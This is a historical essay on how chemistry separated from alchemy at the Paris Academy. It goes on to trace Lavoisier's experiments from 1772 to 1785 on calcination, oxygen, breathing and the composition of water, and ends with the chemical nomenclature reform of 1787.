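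From 1702 Homberg had the protection of his chemistry pupil Philippe, Duke of Orléans, the king's nephew. The duke built a laboratory in the Palais Royal and bought a burning lens about a metre across, which could concentrate enough sunlight to vaporise gold. In their first experiments with the lens, they tried to turn silver into gold. Homberg later wrote in the Academy's journal that he had turned some mercury into gold.

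### Fontenelle's campaign

Homberg's reputation as a gold-maker was awkward for an institution that wanted chemistry to look respectable. Playwrights and popular writers portrayed chymists as fools and cheats. Christophle Glaser, who lectured on chemistry at the royal botanical garden, had spent time in the Bastille on a charge of poisoning. In 1712, after the heir to the throne and his wife died, Homberg faced a similar accusation, and only the king's intervention kept him out of prison.

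Fontenelle, the Academy's secretary, set out to repair chemistry's image, though he did not think much of the subject. He admired sciences deduced from axioms, such as geometry, and regarded chemistry mainly as an aid to medicine. When Homberg published a paper in 1700 that laid the foundations for standardising chemical reagents, Fontenelle missed the point in his summary and dwelt on a passing remark about ground oyster shells as a remedy for stomach acid.

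While Homberg was alive, Fontenelle could say little openly against him because he was a friend of the duke. After Homberg died in 1715, Fontenelle declared in his official eulogy that Homberg was "too capable to aspire to the Philosophers' Stone" and claimed that he had once fled Paris to avoid being associated with a gold-maker. But Homberg had described in print how, at just that time, he was trying to turn mercury into silver with an oil distilled from human excrement. He also left a finished textbook, which he had asked his student Geoffroy to publish. It never appeared, and Principe suggests the Academy may have suppressed it.

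Geoffroy's 1722 paper, which historians often treat as having finally discredited gold-making, described how swindlers faked it but did not state that all gold-making was fraudulent. The swindlers hid gold under the false bottom of a crucible or inside a hollow stirring rod. Geoffroy had copied most of these descriptions from a 1617 book by Michael Maier, who had borrowed much of the material from a 1597 work. Maier was a gold-maker himself and wrote the book to help his colleagues tell true transmutations from false ones. Geoffroy owned more than seventy books on gold-making, and in 1704 he had claimed to make iron from materials that contained no metal.

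Geoffroy's paper was more unusual for its setting than for its contents. A committee chose the papers for the Academy's public assemblies, and his was almost the only one ever presented there without any research results. The following month a popular magazine, the *Mercure Galant*, devoted seven pages to it and ignored the other papers read that day. When the Academy printed it in 1724, Fontenelle added a much harsher commentary. He attacked "les Alchimistes" by name and took care to separate Homberg's work from theirs.

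Principe suggests that a financial crisis prompted the paper. Philippe, by then Regent of France, had backed a bank run by the Scotsman John Law, which issued far more banknotes than the country's gold could cover. The scheme began to collapse in 1720, and a rumour spread that the Regent had ordered the Academy's chemists to make the missing gold. An agent of the English ambassador took the rumour seriously enough to send London a special report on the Regent's abilities in chemistry. A public lecture on fraudulent gold-makers would have been a good way to counter the rumour. The timing fits, and so does the delay in printing, since the Regent died in 1723. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Principe mentions a second possible trigger, a recent book of successful transmutations by a writer with friends in the Academy.

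More than a century later, the journalist Charles Mackay retold the episode in *Popular Delusions* and called Geoffroy's paper "a very satisfactory report" on the tricks of impostors. It may well have been, but a list of tricks does not show whether an honest attempt would succeed.

The ministers and Fontenelle did most to push gold-making out, and none of them were chemists. The chemists Duclos, Homberg and Geoffroy all worked on transmutation. Lemery and his son Louis were the main exceptions among the chemists. The change was also deliberate, which is unusual in the history of a science. Colbert ordered it in 1666, and the Academy publicly complied 56 years later.

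### Gold-making in secret

In private, the Academy's chemists did not comply. Principe searched their notebooks in French archives and found that between 1720 and 1770 nearly all of them either kept trying to transmute metals or at least defended the possibility. Pérez Pariente, citing Principe's book, reports that more members practised alchemy after 1722 than before. Private notes show that Geoffroy himself remained interested.

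Charles François Dufay collected information on transmutation from 1723 until his death in 1739. He also did many experiments, and he recorded in his manuscripts that some of them turned silver into gold. After he died, his colleague Jean Hellot found several flasks in Dufay's house that were meant for preparing the philosophers' stone. Hellot then tried similar experiments.

Guillaume-François Rouelle, whom Principe counts among the most important chemists of the century, kept a secret laboratory in Paris for the same purpose. He spoke more openly in his annual course, where he told students that ordinary natural philosophers doubted transmutation but the most learned chemists did not.

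"Defended the possibility" is a loose category that includes people who may never have tried to make gold. Still, these chemists had good reason to drop the subject if they thought it hopeless, because they risked ridicule and could expect no official credit. They most likely persisted because nobody had given them a scientific reason to stop. The evidence is thinner for Lavoisier's years, where it would be most interesting. Principe wrote in 2017 that he could not yet say whether the search continued during that period.

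### Dumas and Tiffereau

Lavoisier had listed metals as simple substances, but some nineteenth-century chemists began to suspect again that they were compounds. By then chemists had found more than sixty elements, which seemed too many. Potions for Muggles' *Prout's Hypothesis* (2022) describes three other findings that encouraged this suspicion, in an account of a lecture by Principe.

The English physician William Prout noticed in 1815 that the atomic weights of the elements were close to whole multiples of hydrogen's. On the scale then in use, carbon weighed 6, oxygen 8 and sulphur 16, so every element might be condensed hydrogen. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius objected that some elements, notably chlorine and copper, did not fit. The pattern exists because atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which have nearly equal masses. Chlorine and copper are exceptions because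 each is a natural mixture of heavier and lighter atoms.

Chemists also discovered isomers, substances made of the same elements in the same proportions but with different properties. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler set out to make ammonium cyanate and instead got urea, which has the same composition, CH₄N₂O. If arrangement alone could produce such a difference, two metals might also be different arrangements of the same ingredients.

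The third finding concerned ammonium, a group of one nitrogen atom and four hydrogen atoms that can take the place of a metal in salts. In 1808, Berzelius and a colleague passed an electric current through mercury in contact with ammonia solution and obtained what looked like an alloy of mercury with another metal. Neither nitrogen nor hydrogen is a metal, so this other metal appeared to be made of non-metals. *The Mixed Blessings of Pragmatism* (Anatrini, 2023) quotes the two chemists apologising for an "almost alchemical argument" about ammonium.

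Jean-Baptiste Dumas, one of the leading French chemists of the century, drew the conclusion openly. In lectures published in 1837 he said that if elements could be isomers of one another, the search for the philosophers' stone would have some chance of success. He returned to the idea at a scientific meeting in Ipswich in 1851, using groups of three similar elements in which the middle one has the average weight of the other two:

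| Group | Weights | Average of the outer two |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur, selenium, tellurium | 16, 40, 64 | (16 + 64) / 2 = 40 |
| Chlorine, bromine, iodine | 35, 80, 125 | (35 + 125) / 2 = 80 |

Dumas suggested that the middle element might be a compound of the outer two, and that chemists might learn to change similar elements into one another. He did not think this would help anyone turn lead into silver or mercury into gold, the alchemists' favourite projects, because the metals in each pair were not alike in the right way. Michael Faraday, who was in the audience, hoped that Dumas was putting chemists on the right path.

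So the Academy had a serious theoretical reason to listen when a young chemist and photographer, Cyprien-Théodore Tiffereau, announced that he had made gold in Mexico. Tiffereau had put filings of a silver-copper alloy into nitric acid, left them in strong sunlight for weeks, boiled off the liquid and repeated the treatment with fresh acid. The dark residue slowly turned yellow, and assays identified it as gold. He said this had worked three times.

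The Academy heard Tiffereau in October 1853 and appointed Dumas and two other eminent chemists, Louis-Jacques Thenard and Michel-Eugène Chevreul, to investigate. They asked for details of the procedure, which he sent in May 1854, after applying for a patent. By then he could not make the process work in France. He blamed the weaker sunlight and, decades later, the absence of Mexican microbes. Anatrini reports that a metallurgist at the Paris Mint supervised a trial in 1854 and that the authorities considered the matter settled, although the results were ambiguous. According to Principe, the commission never reached a verdict, because nobody had replicated the experiment.

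A simple explanation is that the Mexican silver already contained some gold, which the acid left behind when it dissolved the rest. But nobody had tested this on his sample when Principe found it in the Academy's archives in 2015, still sealed in its paper packet. Two years later, Principe was waiting for permission to analyse a fragment.

Interest faded again towards the end of the century. Principe attributes much of this to occultists, who embarrassed scientists by taking up alchemy as a spiritual doctrine and despising laboratory chemistry. Anatrini puts more weight on chemistry itself, especially the clearer system of atomic weights that Stanislao Cannizzaro proposed in 1858. The two explanations are compatible. Dumas had meanwhile become more cautious. In 1859 he wrote that breaking up the elements would require forces nobody yet knew of, and called it a problem to "ponder for centuries".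 He was right about the forces, but physicists first changed one element into another only sixty years later, in 1919.

### Germany and Sweden

The case against a scientific cause rests mainly on evidence from Paris and on the archival work of one historian, Principe, who sets out much of it in *The Transmutations of Chymistry* (2020). Specialists including Newman have praised the book, but their praise does not replace a second reading of the notebooks. Principe denies that gold-making ended for a single reason. He notes that the growing French glass and porcelain industries offered chemists a more secure living, and that research on other places has hardly begun.

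German authors kept publishing about gold-making into the 1760s, long after the French and English had stopped. Principe suggests that Germany and Sweden had no scientific authority as central and visible as the Paris Academy, or that mining mattered more to their economies. Stahl went from supporting gold-making to criticizing it at about the same time as the French, and this coincided with his move from a university to a royal court. That would fit an explanation based on social standing, although one man's career is weak evidence.

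Principe's account fits Sweden less easily. *Speaking About the Other Ones* (Fors, 2015) describes the laboratory of the Board of Mines, the state body that supervised Swedish mining. Gold-making lost its place there in the 1720s, when the Board's president was Count Gustav Bonde, a powerful politician and practising alchemist. Georg Brandt, who ran the laboratory from 1727, ridiculed seekers of the philosophers' stone in lectures to small groups of students but published nothing against them. Public criticism began only in the 1760s, when Bonde's generation was dying out. Swedish chemists thus kept their doubts private while gold-making was still respectable, unlike French chemists, who concealed their continuing hopes of making gold after the pursuit had become disreputable.

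The Swedes may also have had a scientific reason for their doubts. In *The Limits of Matter*, Fors argues that officials at the Board were working with something like Lavoisier's later rule for recognising an element, which discourages hopes of transmutation. They used it to identify cobalt, nickel and molybdenum as new elements. Golinski (2016), reviewing the book, finds the research meticulous but complains that Fors says little about how the assayers worked, the supposed source of the new idea. Golinski also describes the decline of belief in transmutation as slow and uneven.

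A change of concept may therefore have contributed in Sweden, though it took decades and nobody there refuted transmutation either. In Paris, administrators and a publicist separated chemistry from alchemy half a century before Lavoisier's main work, without needing a conceptual breakthrough. The usual candidate for the breakthrough that made chemistry a science is Lavoisier's later explanation of why metals gain weight when they burn.

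## From phlogiston to oxygen: Lavoisier's experiments, 1772 to 1785

Chemists had an explanation of burning long before Lavoisier, and it served them well. According to Stahl, everything that burns contains phlogiston and gives it off in burning. Charcoal leaves hardly any ash, so it had to consist almost entirely of phlogiston. A metal was a compound of its calx with phlogiston. On this view, the two commonest operations of the furnace were one process running in opposite directions:

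metal → calx + phlogiston (heating a metal in air)

calx + phlogiston → metal (heating a calx with charcoal).

Stahl was right that a burning log and a lump of lead crumbling to powder, or calx, are examples of the same process, though they look different. His theory also explained why charcoal from any tree could turn the calx of almost any common metal back into metal. The theory held that all metals contain phlogiston, which explained why they resemble one another much more closely than their calces do. Later chemists applied the theory to breathing. As Bohning describes, they thought that animals exhale phlogiston, and that mice die and candles go out in a closed jar once the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold.

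Most of Stahl's statements about metals are still true if "loses phlogiston" means "combines with oxygen" and "takes up phlogiston" means "gives up oxygen". This translation fails for weight, because a metal that loses a substance should become lighter, but metals become heavier when they combine with oxygen.

### The weight of a calx

Guerlac (1961), in *Lavoisier—The Crucial Year*, went through the older literature and found that chemists disagreed about whether metals gain weight when calcined. Historians had long assumed that everyone knew about the gain and that phlogiston chemists stubbornly ignored it. Nobody doubted that lead gains about 10 per cent, and Boyle reported in 1673 that copper, tin, iron and zinc gain weight too. But Simon Boulduc of the Paris Academy found that antimony lost weight, and the Dutch physicist Nicolas Hartsoeker kept lead under a burning glass for days and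 saw no gain. Rudolph Vogel of Göttingen concluded from his own trials in 1753 that only lead becomes heavier. Rouelle, the secret gold-maker who taught Lavoisier chemistry, told his students that the gain in antimony was only apparent.

Such mistakes were easy to make. Hot metal spatters and gives off fumes, and a sample heated too briefly is only partly calcined. Boulduc's antimony was crude ore, about a quarter of it sulphur, which burned away.

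Chemists who accepted the weight gain could explain it without giving up phlogiston. Boyle thought particles of fire passed through the vessel and lodged in the metal. Boerhaave found that an iron bar weighs the same hot as cold, which counted against Boyle's idea. He suspected the extra weight came from impurities in the crucible or the stirring ladle. In 1764 Chardenon, a Dijon physician, argued that phlogiston is naturally light and lifts whatever contains it.

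Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a Dijon lawyer who had taught himself chemistry from books, settled around 1770 whether metals gain weight when heated in air. He heated weighed samples of copper, iron, steel, tin, antimony, bismuth and zinc in open vessels for one to five hours, exposing all of the metal to the air. Every sample gained weight, each metal in its own proportion. He also heated copper shavings for five hours in a small porcelain vessel that had sealed itself, and they hardly changed.

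Guyton still believed in phlogiston. He argued that it is lighter than air and therefore buoys up a metal, as a cork tied to a sunken stone makes the stone weigh less in water. But a metal takes up far too little space for this to work. If 110 grams of lead calx turn into 100 grams of lead, the phlogiston must displace at least 10 grams of air, which fill about eight litres, while 100 grams of lead fill less than a hundredth of a litre.

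Pierre-Joseph Macquer, a senior chemist of the Paris Academy, read a report on this work to his colleagues on 8 February 1772. He praised the experiments but doubted the explanation. Lavoisier, then 28, attended, and Guerlac thinks the report helped turn him towards combustion. The timing fits well, but Lavoisier hardly ever mentioned Guyton's experiments in print, so the evidence is circumstantial. It is clearer that the famous difficulty for phlogiston was firmly established only months before Lavoisier began work on it.

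### Telling gases apart

Guyton's experiment with sealed copper confirmed that metals need air to calcine. Most chemists thought that the air assisted calcination without entering the metal. To find out whether it did enter, somebody had to collect the air and measure it.

The English clergyman Stephen Hales had shown how to measure the air held in solids in the 1720s. He heated all kinds of solids and led the air they gave off into a vessel standing upside down in water, where he could read its volume. Many solids held a great deal of air, all of which Hales took to be ordinary air with various impurities.

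Black's experiments of 1756 suggested otherwise. When chalk turns to quicklime in the fire, it loses a gas that Black called fixed air:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂.

By this equation, pure chalk loses 44 per cent of its weight. Fixed air also turns limewater cloudy by re-forming the chalk, and ordinary air barely does so. In 1766 Henry Cavendish, a wealthy English experimenter, described a different gas, which he obtained by dissolving metals in acid. It burned, and he believed that it was phlogiston itself. The Swedish pharmacist Carl Wilhelm Scheele and the English minister Joseph Priestley later isolated a third gas independently of each other, Scheele first. Chemists could recognise each gas by a few simple tests:

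| Name at the time | Typical source | Lighted candle | Limewater | Modern name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed air | Chalk, with heat or acid | Goes out | Turns cloudy | Carbon dioxide |
| Inflammable air | Metal in acid | Sets the gas alight | Stays clear | Hydrogen |
| Dephlogisticated or vital air | Heated calx of mercury | Burns far more brightly | Stays clear | Oxygen |
| Mephitic air | Air after a metal has calcined in it | Goes out | Stays clear | Mostly nitrogen |

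French chemists were slow to learn of the British work. A medical journal printed a short extract from Black's paper in 1758, but the editor added a footnote rejecting his conclusion on Rouelle's authority. Macquer's standard dictionary of chemistry, published in 1766, did not mention Black. Guerlac concludes that in the summer of 1772 Lavoisier knew Hales's book well but almost nothing of Black, Cavendish or Priestley. Lavoisier therefore began by asking whether metals contain air, without suspecting that there was more than one kind of air.

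### The autumn of 1772

In the spring of 1771 Lavoisier drew up a list of research he meant to do. It covered saltpetre, indigo, the barometer, street lighting and his instruments for measuring the density of liquids, but not combustion.

Besides Guyton's results, something assayers already knew seems to have changed Lavoisier's mind. Lead calx froths and hisses when charcoal turns it back into metal, and Johann Cramer warned in his handbook for assayers that they would lose much of the lead unless they heated it gently. Lavoisier suspected that the froth was escaping air. That summer he and several colleagues borrowed the Academy's great burning lens, which Homberg had used to try to turn silver into gold. They mainly wanted to find out why diamonds disappear in strong heat. In a memorandum of 8 August on other uses for the lens, Lavoisier wrote that air seemed to enter into most minerals,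 even metals, in great abundance. He wanted to use the lens with Hales's apparatus to measure the air that metals took in or gave off, but feared that the practical difficulties would be too great.

He then heard that the Paris pharmacist Pierre Mitouard had seen signs that burning phosphorus absorbs air. On 10 September he bought an ounce of German phosphorus from Mitouard and tried burning a little in a bottle with a bladder tied over its neck. By 20 October he had established that the acid formed by burning phosphorus weighs more than the phosphorus did. In modern terms,

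4 P + 5 O₂ → 2 P₂O₅,

so 100 grains of phosphorus should yield 229 grains of the white product. This gain is about thirteen times that of lead and very hard to overlook. The product also draws moisture from the air, which makes it heavier still, and Lavoisier admitted in October that he could not easily measure the true increase.

Around 24 October, he found that sulphur gains weight in the same way. Within days he heated lead calx with charcoal in a version of Hales's apparatus and collected gas with about a thousand times the volume of the calx.

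Lavoisier recorded these results in a note dated 1 November 1772 and had the Academy's secretary keep it sealed because, he explained, it is hard to avoid letting slip to friends something that might lead them to the same discovery. He attributed the weight that phosphorus and sulphur gained to "a prodigious quantity of air", and he extended the explanation to every substance that gains weight when burned or calcined. He called the discovery one of the most interesting since Stahl.

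He was right that metals gain weight from the air, but his evidence from lead was weaker than he thought. Charcoal does not simply drive the gas out of a calx:

2 PbO + C → 2 Pb + CO₂.

The gas in Lavoisier's vessel was largely fixed air, and part of its substance came from the charcoal, so he could not tell from this experiment what the lead had originally taken up.

### The plan of February 1773

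Lavoisier now read whatever he could find about gases. On 20 February 1773 he opened a new laboratory notebook with the memorandum in which he predicted a revolution. He misdated it 1772, which would have placed it before his first experiments on combustion. Guerlac worked out that Lavoisier must have written it in 1773, when he already had his results for phosphorus, sulphur and lead.

In the French text that Guerlac reprints, Lavoisier proposed a long series of experiments on the gas that bodies release and the air that they absorb. He compared the work of Hales, Black, Priestley and others to separate pieces of a great chain. He planned to repeat all of it with new precautions and join the pieces into a theory. He would start with the processes that take up air, because he wanted to know where the gas in bodies came from before he followed it through their reactions. These processes were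 plant growth, the breathing of animals, combustion, calcination in some circumstances, and certain chemical combinations.

Lavoisier left open the central question of whether the gas that bodies release is ordinary air combined with some volatile part of those bodies or a substance extracted from the atmosphere. The second possibility is close to what he eventually found, although he did not yet have a particular substance in mind.

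Lavoisier's plan did not include the rest of his later theory. He did not mention phlogiston, calx of mercury or any division of the air into two gases. He wrote that plants and animals combine air with water, fire and earth to make all the compounds we know. He was still treating water as one of the old elements, an assumption behind the plan that he had to abandon ten years later.

He carried out the first part quickly, reporting his experiments to the Academy over the spring and summer of 1773 and publishing them as a book in January 1774. He could not tell from them what metals absorb. He had not even decided between Black's account of fixed air and a rival German theory about an oily acid, according to Guerlac's later biographical article, *Lavoisier Antoine-Laurent*.

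### The red calx of mercury

To learn what a metal absorbs, Lavoisier needed a calx that would turn back into metal without charcoal. He tried calx of iron under the burning lens, but the gas it released mixed with the air already in the vessel, and he could not tell which of the two his tests were detecting.

In 1774 two French chemists, Pierre Bayen and Louis-Claude Cadet, drew attention to a better material that Lavoisier had not planned to use, a red powder that forms when mercury is heated in air for a long time. They reported that stronger heat alone turned it back into mercury. Other chemists doubted that such a substance could be a true calx, and the Academy appointed a committee, including Lavoisier, to investigate.

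Priestley was studying the same powder. On 1 August 1774 he heated some with a twelve-inch lens and collected a gas in which a candle burned with a remarkably strong flame. He mentioned this to Lavoisier and others on a visit to Paris in October. (Bohning dates their meeting to August, apparently confusing it with the experiment.) Priestley still mistook the gas for a variety of "nitrous air" (nitric oxide).

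Lavoisier presented his own results to the Academy in late April 1775. He began by showing that the red calx behaves like other calces. *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals* describes how he mixed one ounce of it with 48 grains of powdered charcoal, heated the mixture in a small glass retort and led the gas under a bell jar full of water. He collected 64 cubic inches. The gas put out candles, killed animals in seconds and clouded limewater, so it was fixed air, as with every other calx.

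Then he heated an ounce of the calx by itself. It took a stronger fire and two and a half hours, and he collected 78 cubic inches of a gas that failed every test for fixed air. Candles flared up in it, and charcoal burned almost as brilliantly as phosphorus. Comparing the two trials, he could see that fixed air is not present in a calx beforehand. It forms when the gas from the calx meets the charcoal:

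2 HgO → 2 Hg + O₂

C + O₂ → CO₂.

The weights were less satisfactory. Lavoisier recovered 522 grains of mercury from one French ounce (576 grains) of calx. If the missing 54 grains were all gas, each cubic inch weighed 0.69 grain, compared with the modern figure of about 0.51 for oxygen. He should have obtained about 533 grains of mercury, so he probably lost some. These figures were too rough to distinguish the new gas from ordinary air by weight.

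In 1775 Lavoisier concluded that the metal absorbs "the air itself entire", and that the air comes out again somewhat purer. In the version he read again in August 1778 and then published, the metal absorbs only "the most salubrious and purest portion of the air". He had gone from treating air as a single substance that metals absorb to treating it as a mixture from which they take one ingredient.

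A sentence that he cut from the first version helps to explain the mistake. He had tested the gas by adding a third of its volume of nitrous air, and it had shrunk just as common air does. Nitric oxide combines with oxygen to form a brown gas that dissolves in water:

2 NO + O₂ → 2 NO₂.

By this equation, one measure of nitric oxide uses up half a measure of oxygen. Three measures of common air contain about 0.6 measures of oxygen, which is enough. The nitric oxide therefore runs out first in both common air and pure oxygen, and the volume shrinks by the same amount.

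Priestley made the same mistake on 1 March 1775, at almost the same time as Lavoisier was doing his own trials at a friend's country house. But Priestley left his mixture overnight and happened to put a candle into it. The candle still burned, although common air would have been spent by then. He added more nitrous air, which made the gas shrink further, and found that a mouse lived in it at least twice as long as he would have expected in common air. He decided the gas was between four and five times as good as common air. As a believer in phlogiston, he thought it supported burning so well because it contained little phlogiston and could absorb a great deal. He named it dephlogisticated air.

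Advance sheets of Priestley's book reached Paris by December 1775. *Lavoisier Antoine-Laurent* reports that Lavoisier then repeated the work and called the gas "the dephlogisticated air of M. Prisley" in his notebook. Guerlac thinks Lavoisier owed little to the conversation of 1774, since the Academy was already examining the calx, but undeniably owed a debt to the book. The two versions of Lavoisier's paper support this judgement, since he named Priestley in the first, on a different point, but not in the second. In his textbook of 1789 he wrote that he, Priestley and Scheele had discovered the gas at almost the same time, although in April 1775 he had the gas in his bell jar and still took it for common air.

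### Twelve days at the furnace

Once Lavoisier thought of air as a mixture, he could use mercury to separate it. He worked on this in the spring of 1776. *Elements of Chemistry*, the English translation of his textbook, gives the fullest figures. He says he combined several runs into one account there because it is hard to save all the gas and all the powder in the same trial.

1. He put four ounces of mercury into a glass flask with a long bent neck. The neck opened under a bell jar that stood in a trough of mercury. The flask and jar together held about 50 cubic inches of air.
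2. He kept the mercury just below boiling for twelve days. Red specks appeared on the second day and increased for several days more.
3. When no more formed, he let everything cool. Between 42 and 43 cubic inches of air remained, so 7 to 8 had disappeared. A taper went out in the remaining air, and animals suffocated in it within seconds.
4. He collected the red powder, which weighed 45 grains.
5. He heated the powder more strongly in a small retort until it vanished. It gave 41½ grains of liquid mercury and 7 to 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a taper burned with a dazzling light.
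6. He mixed this gas with the 42 cubic inches left over from the third step and had ordinary air again.

He corrected the volumes to a standard temperature and pressure. Less than 2 per cent of the mercury had calcined, but that was enough to draw up an account:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the calx lost on turning back into mercury | 45 − 41½ | 3½ grains |
| Weight of the gas collected, at about half a grain per cubic inch | 7 to 8 × ½ | 3½ to 4 grains |
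| Air that disappeared while the calx formed | 50 − (42 to 43) | 7 to 8 cubic inches |
| Gas that came out of the calx | measured directly | 7 to 8 cubic inches |

The modern equation predicts 41.7 grains of mercury and 3.3 grains of oxygen from 45 grains of calx, so Lavoisier's weights were good.

These figures make the older explanations unlikely. If Boyle's fire particles had made the calx heavier, it would have lost more than the weight of the gas when it turned back into mercury. If dirt from the vessel had added the weight, it would have stayed in the retort, but the retort was empty. Lavoisier's own 1775 theory, that mercury absorbs air whole, also fails, because the air left behind would have been ordinary air. The fire could not have created the bright-burning gas in the fifth step, since the gas matched the volume that had disappeared earlier, and adding it back restored the original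 air.

The experiment does not rule out a weightless phlogiston. A defender could say that mercury gives it off while taking up the gas, and weighing could not prove him wrong. The gas measurement is also imprecise, since an error of one cubic inch changes the calculated weight by half a grain. Lavoisier got a closer match between the weight the metal gained and the weight of gas lost by burning iron in pure vital air. A hundred grains of iron gained 35 grains, and 70 cubic inches of gas disappeared, which weigh 35 grains at half a grain per cubic inch. The match is suspiciously exact for such round figures, and a modern chemist would expect a gain of about 38 grains.

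Mercury does not remove all the oxygen from air. The 50 cubic inches of air contained about 10½ cubic inches of oxygen, and the mercury absorbed roughly three-quarters of it. Lavoisier knew that some remained, and estimated that vital air (oxygen) made up 27 per cent of the atmosphere. The true figure is 21 per cent by volume.

Lavoisier's plan of 1773 had called for studying calcination and for following a gas into a compound and out again. In the mercury experiment he did both. But he owed the choice of calx to Bayen and Cadet, and he owed Priestley the discovery that its gas was better than common air.

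### Heat, breathing and acids

Lavoisier could now explain the weight, but phlogiston chemists had the simpler account of the flame. He still had to explain why a metal or a piece of charcoal gives out heat and light when it combines with part of the air. He answered that every gas is a compound of a base and a weightless "matter of fire", which keeps it gaseous. When charcoal takes the base out of vital air, the fire escapes as heat and light. This idea predated the plan. He had been thinking about air as a compound containing fire since 1766, and by the summer of 1772 he had sketched a theory of the elements on that basis.

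Critics have complained that Lavoisier merely moved phlogiston from the fuel to the air. Guerlac concedes that the complaint has some merit, since phlogiston and Lavoisier's "matter of fire" were both fluids too light to weigh, but adds that the matter of fire could at least be measured. In 1782 and 1783 Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace measured it by putting a hot or burning object in a vessel packed in ice and weighing the water that ran out. Physicists later gave up the matter of fire, so half of the new theory of combustion was wrong, though the measurements remained useful.

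Lavoisier had included breathing on his list of 1773, and he took it up through his work on the new gas, vital air. In October 1776 he found that birds live much longer in vital air than in common air and turn both into a gas that contains fixed air. He concluded that breathing resembles the slow burning of charcoal. When he and Laplace put a guinea pig in the ice vessel, it gave out more heat than charcoal did when it produced the same amount of fixed air. In 1785 he correctly suggested that the animal also burns hydrogen to water.

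Lavoisier's theory of acids came out of his experiments. Phosphorus and sulphur both gave acids when burned, and in 1776 he showed that nitric acid contains vital air too. By 1779 he believed that all acids owed their acidity to vital air, and he named its base *oxygine*, the begetter of acids. He had generalised too far, because muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid (HCl), contains no oxygen. Lavoisier admitted that nobody had found any in it, but he assumed that somebody would.

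### Making water and taking it apart

His mistake about acids delayed his understanding of inflammable air. If burning means combining with oxygen, this gas must form something when it burns. In September 1777 he burned some with the chemist Jean Bucquet, who expected fixed air, but limewater, which fixed air turns cloudy, stayed clear. Lavoisier tried again in the winter of 1781–82, looking for an acid, and found no product. The gas forms water when it burns, and a few drops are easy to miss when testing for something else.

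Phlogiston chemists had a strong argument against Lavoisier. A metal gives off inflammable air when it dissolves in acid, but its calx does not. They could easily explain this, since they believed that the metal contained phlogiston and the calx had lost it. Lavoisier held that the metal was the simple substance and the calx the compound, so he had to explain where else the inflammable air came from.

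Lavoisier was sure that matter could not have vanished in his own trials, so he and Laplace designed a larger apparatus in which steady streams of inflammable air (hydrogen) and dephlogisticated air (oxygen) met and burned at a double nozzle. It was ready in June 1783, the same month that Cavendish's assistant, Charles Blagden, visited Paris and told members of the Academy that Cavendish had exploded the two gases together and obtained pure water. Priestley had noticed a dew in similar experiments, and Cavendish had identified it as water.

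On 24 June Lavoisier and Laplace burned the two gases in front of Blagden and several academicians. The liquid they collected was not acid, did not cloud limewater and seemed as pure as distilled water:

2 H₂ + O₂ → 2 H₂O.

Lavoisier and his colleagues had not measured the gases exactly, so he could not show that the water weighed as much as the gases that formed it. He assumed it did, arguing that a whole equals the sum of its parts and that only water had formed. Even so, in November he told the Academy that water is a compound. Cavendish, who had made water the same way, concluded instead that both gases had contained water all along.

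The best reply to Cavendish was to start with water and get the gases out. Lavoisier came to this through ballooning. On 1 December 1783 the physicist Jacques Charles and an assistant flew about nine leagues from Paris under a balloon filled with inflammable air, and the Academy appointed a committee to find a cheap way of making light gas. Lavoisier was its secretary. With Jean-Baptiste Meusnier, a young military engineer, he let water drip through a red-hot gun barrel in March 1784 and collected 82 pints of inflammable air. The iron kept the oxygen:

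3 Fe + 4 H₂O → Fe₃O₄ + 4 H₂.

The black oxide that formed in the barrel, where the oxygen came from water, is the same compound that forms when iron burns in pure oxygen gas.

Lavoisier and Meusnier repeated both operations on a large scale on 27 and 28 February 1785, before an Academy committee and invited guests. Meusnier had redesigned the gas holders to measure how much gas flowed out and how fast. One trial produced more than 160 litres of inflammable air. Claude-Louis Berthollet, a leading chemist who followed the work closely, sided with Lavoisier afterwards.

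Lavoisier could now say where the inflammable air came from when a metal dissolves. He thought that the metal takes oxygen from the water and becomes a calx, and that the acid then dissolves the calx. For zinc in sulphuric acid:

Zn + H₂O → ZnO + H₂

ZnO + H₂SO₄ → ZnSO₄ + H₂O.

A calx already has its oxygen, so it goes straight to the second step and releases no gas. Chemists today say that the hydrogen comes from the acid, but the two steps add up to the correct overall reaction, Zn + H₂SO₄ → ZnSO₄ + H₂. Lavoisier could now explain the one common laboratory fact that previously only the phlogiston chemists could explain.

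Lavoisier's plan of 1773 included none of the work on water. He had been looking for the missing product since 1777 and had built an apparatus large enough to reveal it, so he might well have found water without Blagden's news. He would have had much less reason to pass steam over hot iron if there had been no demand in Paris for balloon gas.

### The attack on phlogiston

Lavoisier was slow to criticize phlogiston in public. He left phlogiston alone when he set out to study air in 1773, and first criticized it, cautiously, in a paper on combustion in November 1777. He attacked it openly only when he could explain what happens to metals in acid. That attack, *Réflexions sur le phlogistique*, dates from 1785. The Academy printed it in 1786 in its much-delayed volume for 1783, which is probably why Bohning's account dates the attack to both 1783 and 1785.

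Lavoisier began with weight. Stahl had treated phlogiston as a heavy, earthy substance and had tried to find its weight in sulphur, so his theory implied that bodies should become lighter as they burn. Later chemists, among them Macquer and the pharmacist Antoine Baumé, had changed the theory to fit new experiments. Lavoisier thought these changes made matters worse, because chemists gave phlogiston weight in some explanations and none in others, and had it pass through the walls of a vessel only when they needed it to. He called it "a veritable Proteus", after the Greek god who escaped capture by changing shape. Chalmers makes the same complaint about Boyle's particles.

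The criticism was fair to phlogiston theory as chemists used it in 1785, but less so to Stahl's original version, which made a definite prediction about weight that Guyton's crucible experiments had refuted. Lavoisier's own matter of fire was also weightless and able to pass through glass. His case for oxygen was stronger, because he could collect it in a jar, weigh it, combine it with a metal and recover it.

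## New names, new elements and how much was new

When Lavoisier attacked phlogiston in 1785, most chemists still called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", a name that assumed phlogiston existed. Many other names came from a substance's appearance, its inventor or a planet. Lavoisier, Guyton de Morveau, Berthollet and Antoine-François de Fourcroy decided to replace most of these names. Lavoisier read their outline to the Paris Academy on 18 April 1787, and Guyton, who had already argued for such a reform, developed the outline in a second paper on 2 May.

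The reformers wanted chemists to be able to read a compound's composition from its name. A simple substance had a simple name, and a compound took its name from its parts. A metal combined with oxygen was now called an "oxide" instead of a calx. The reformers believed every acid consisted of oxygen and some other substance, so they named each acid after the other substance and used the ending to show how much oxygen it held. Sulphuric acid, whose salts were called sulphates, had more oxygen than sulphurous acid, whose salts were called sulphites.

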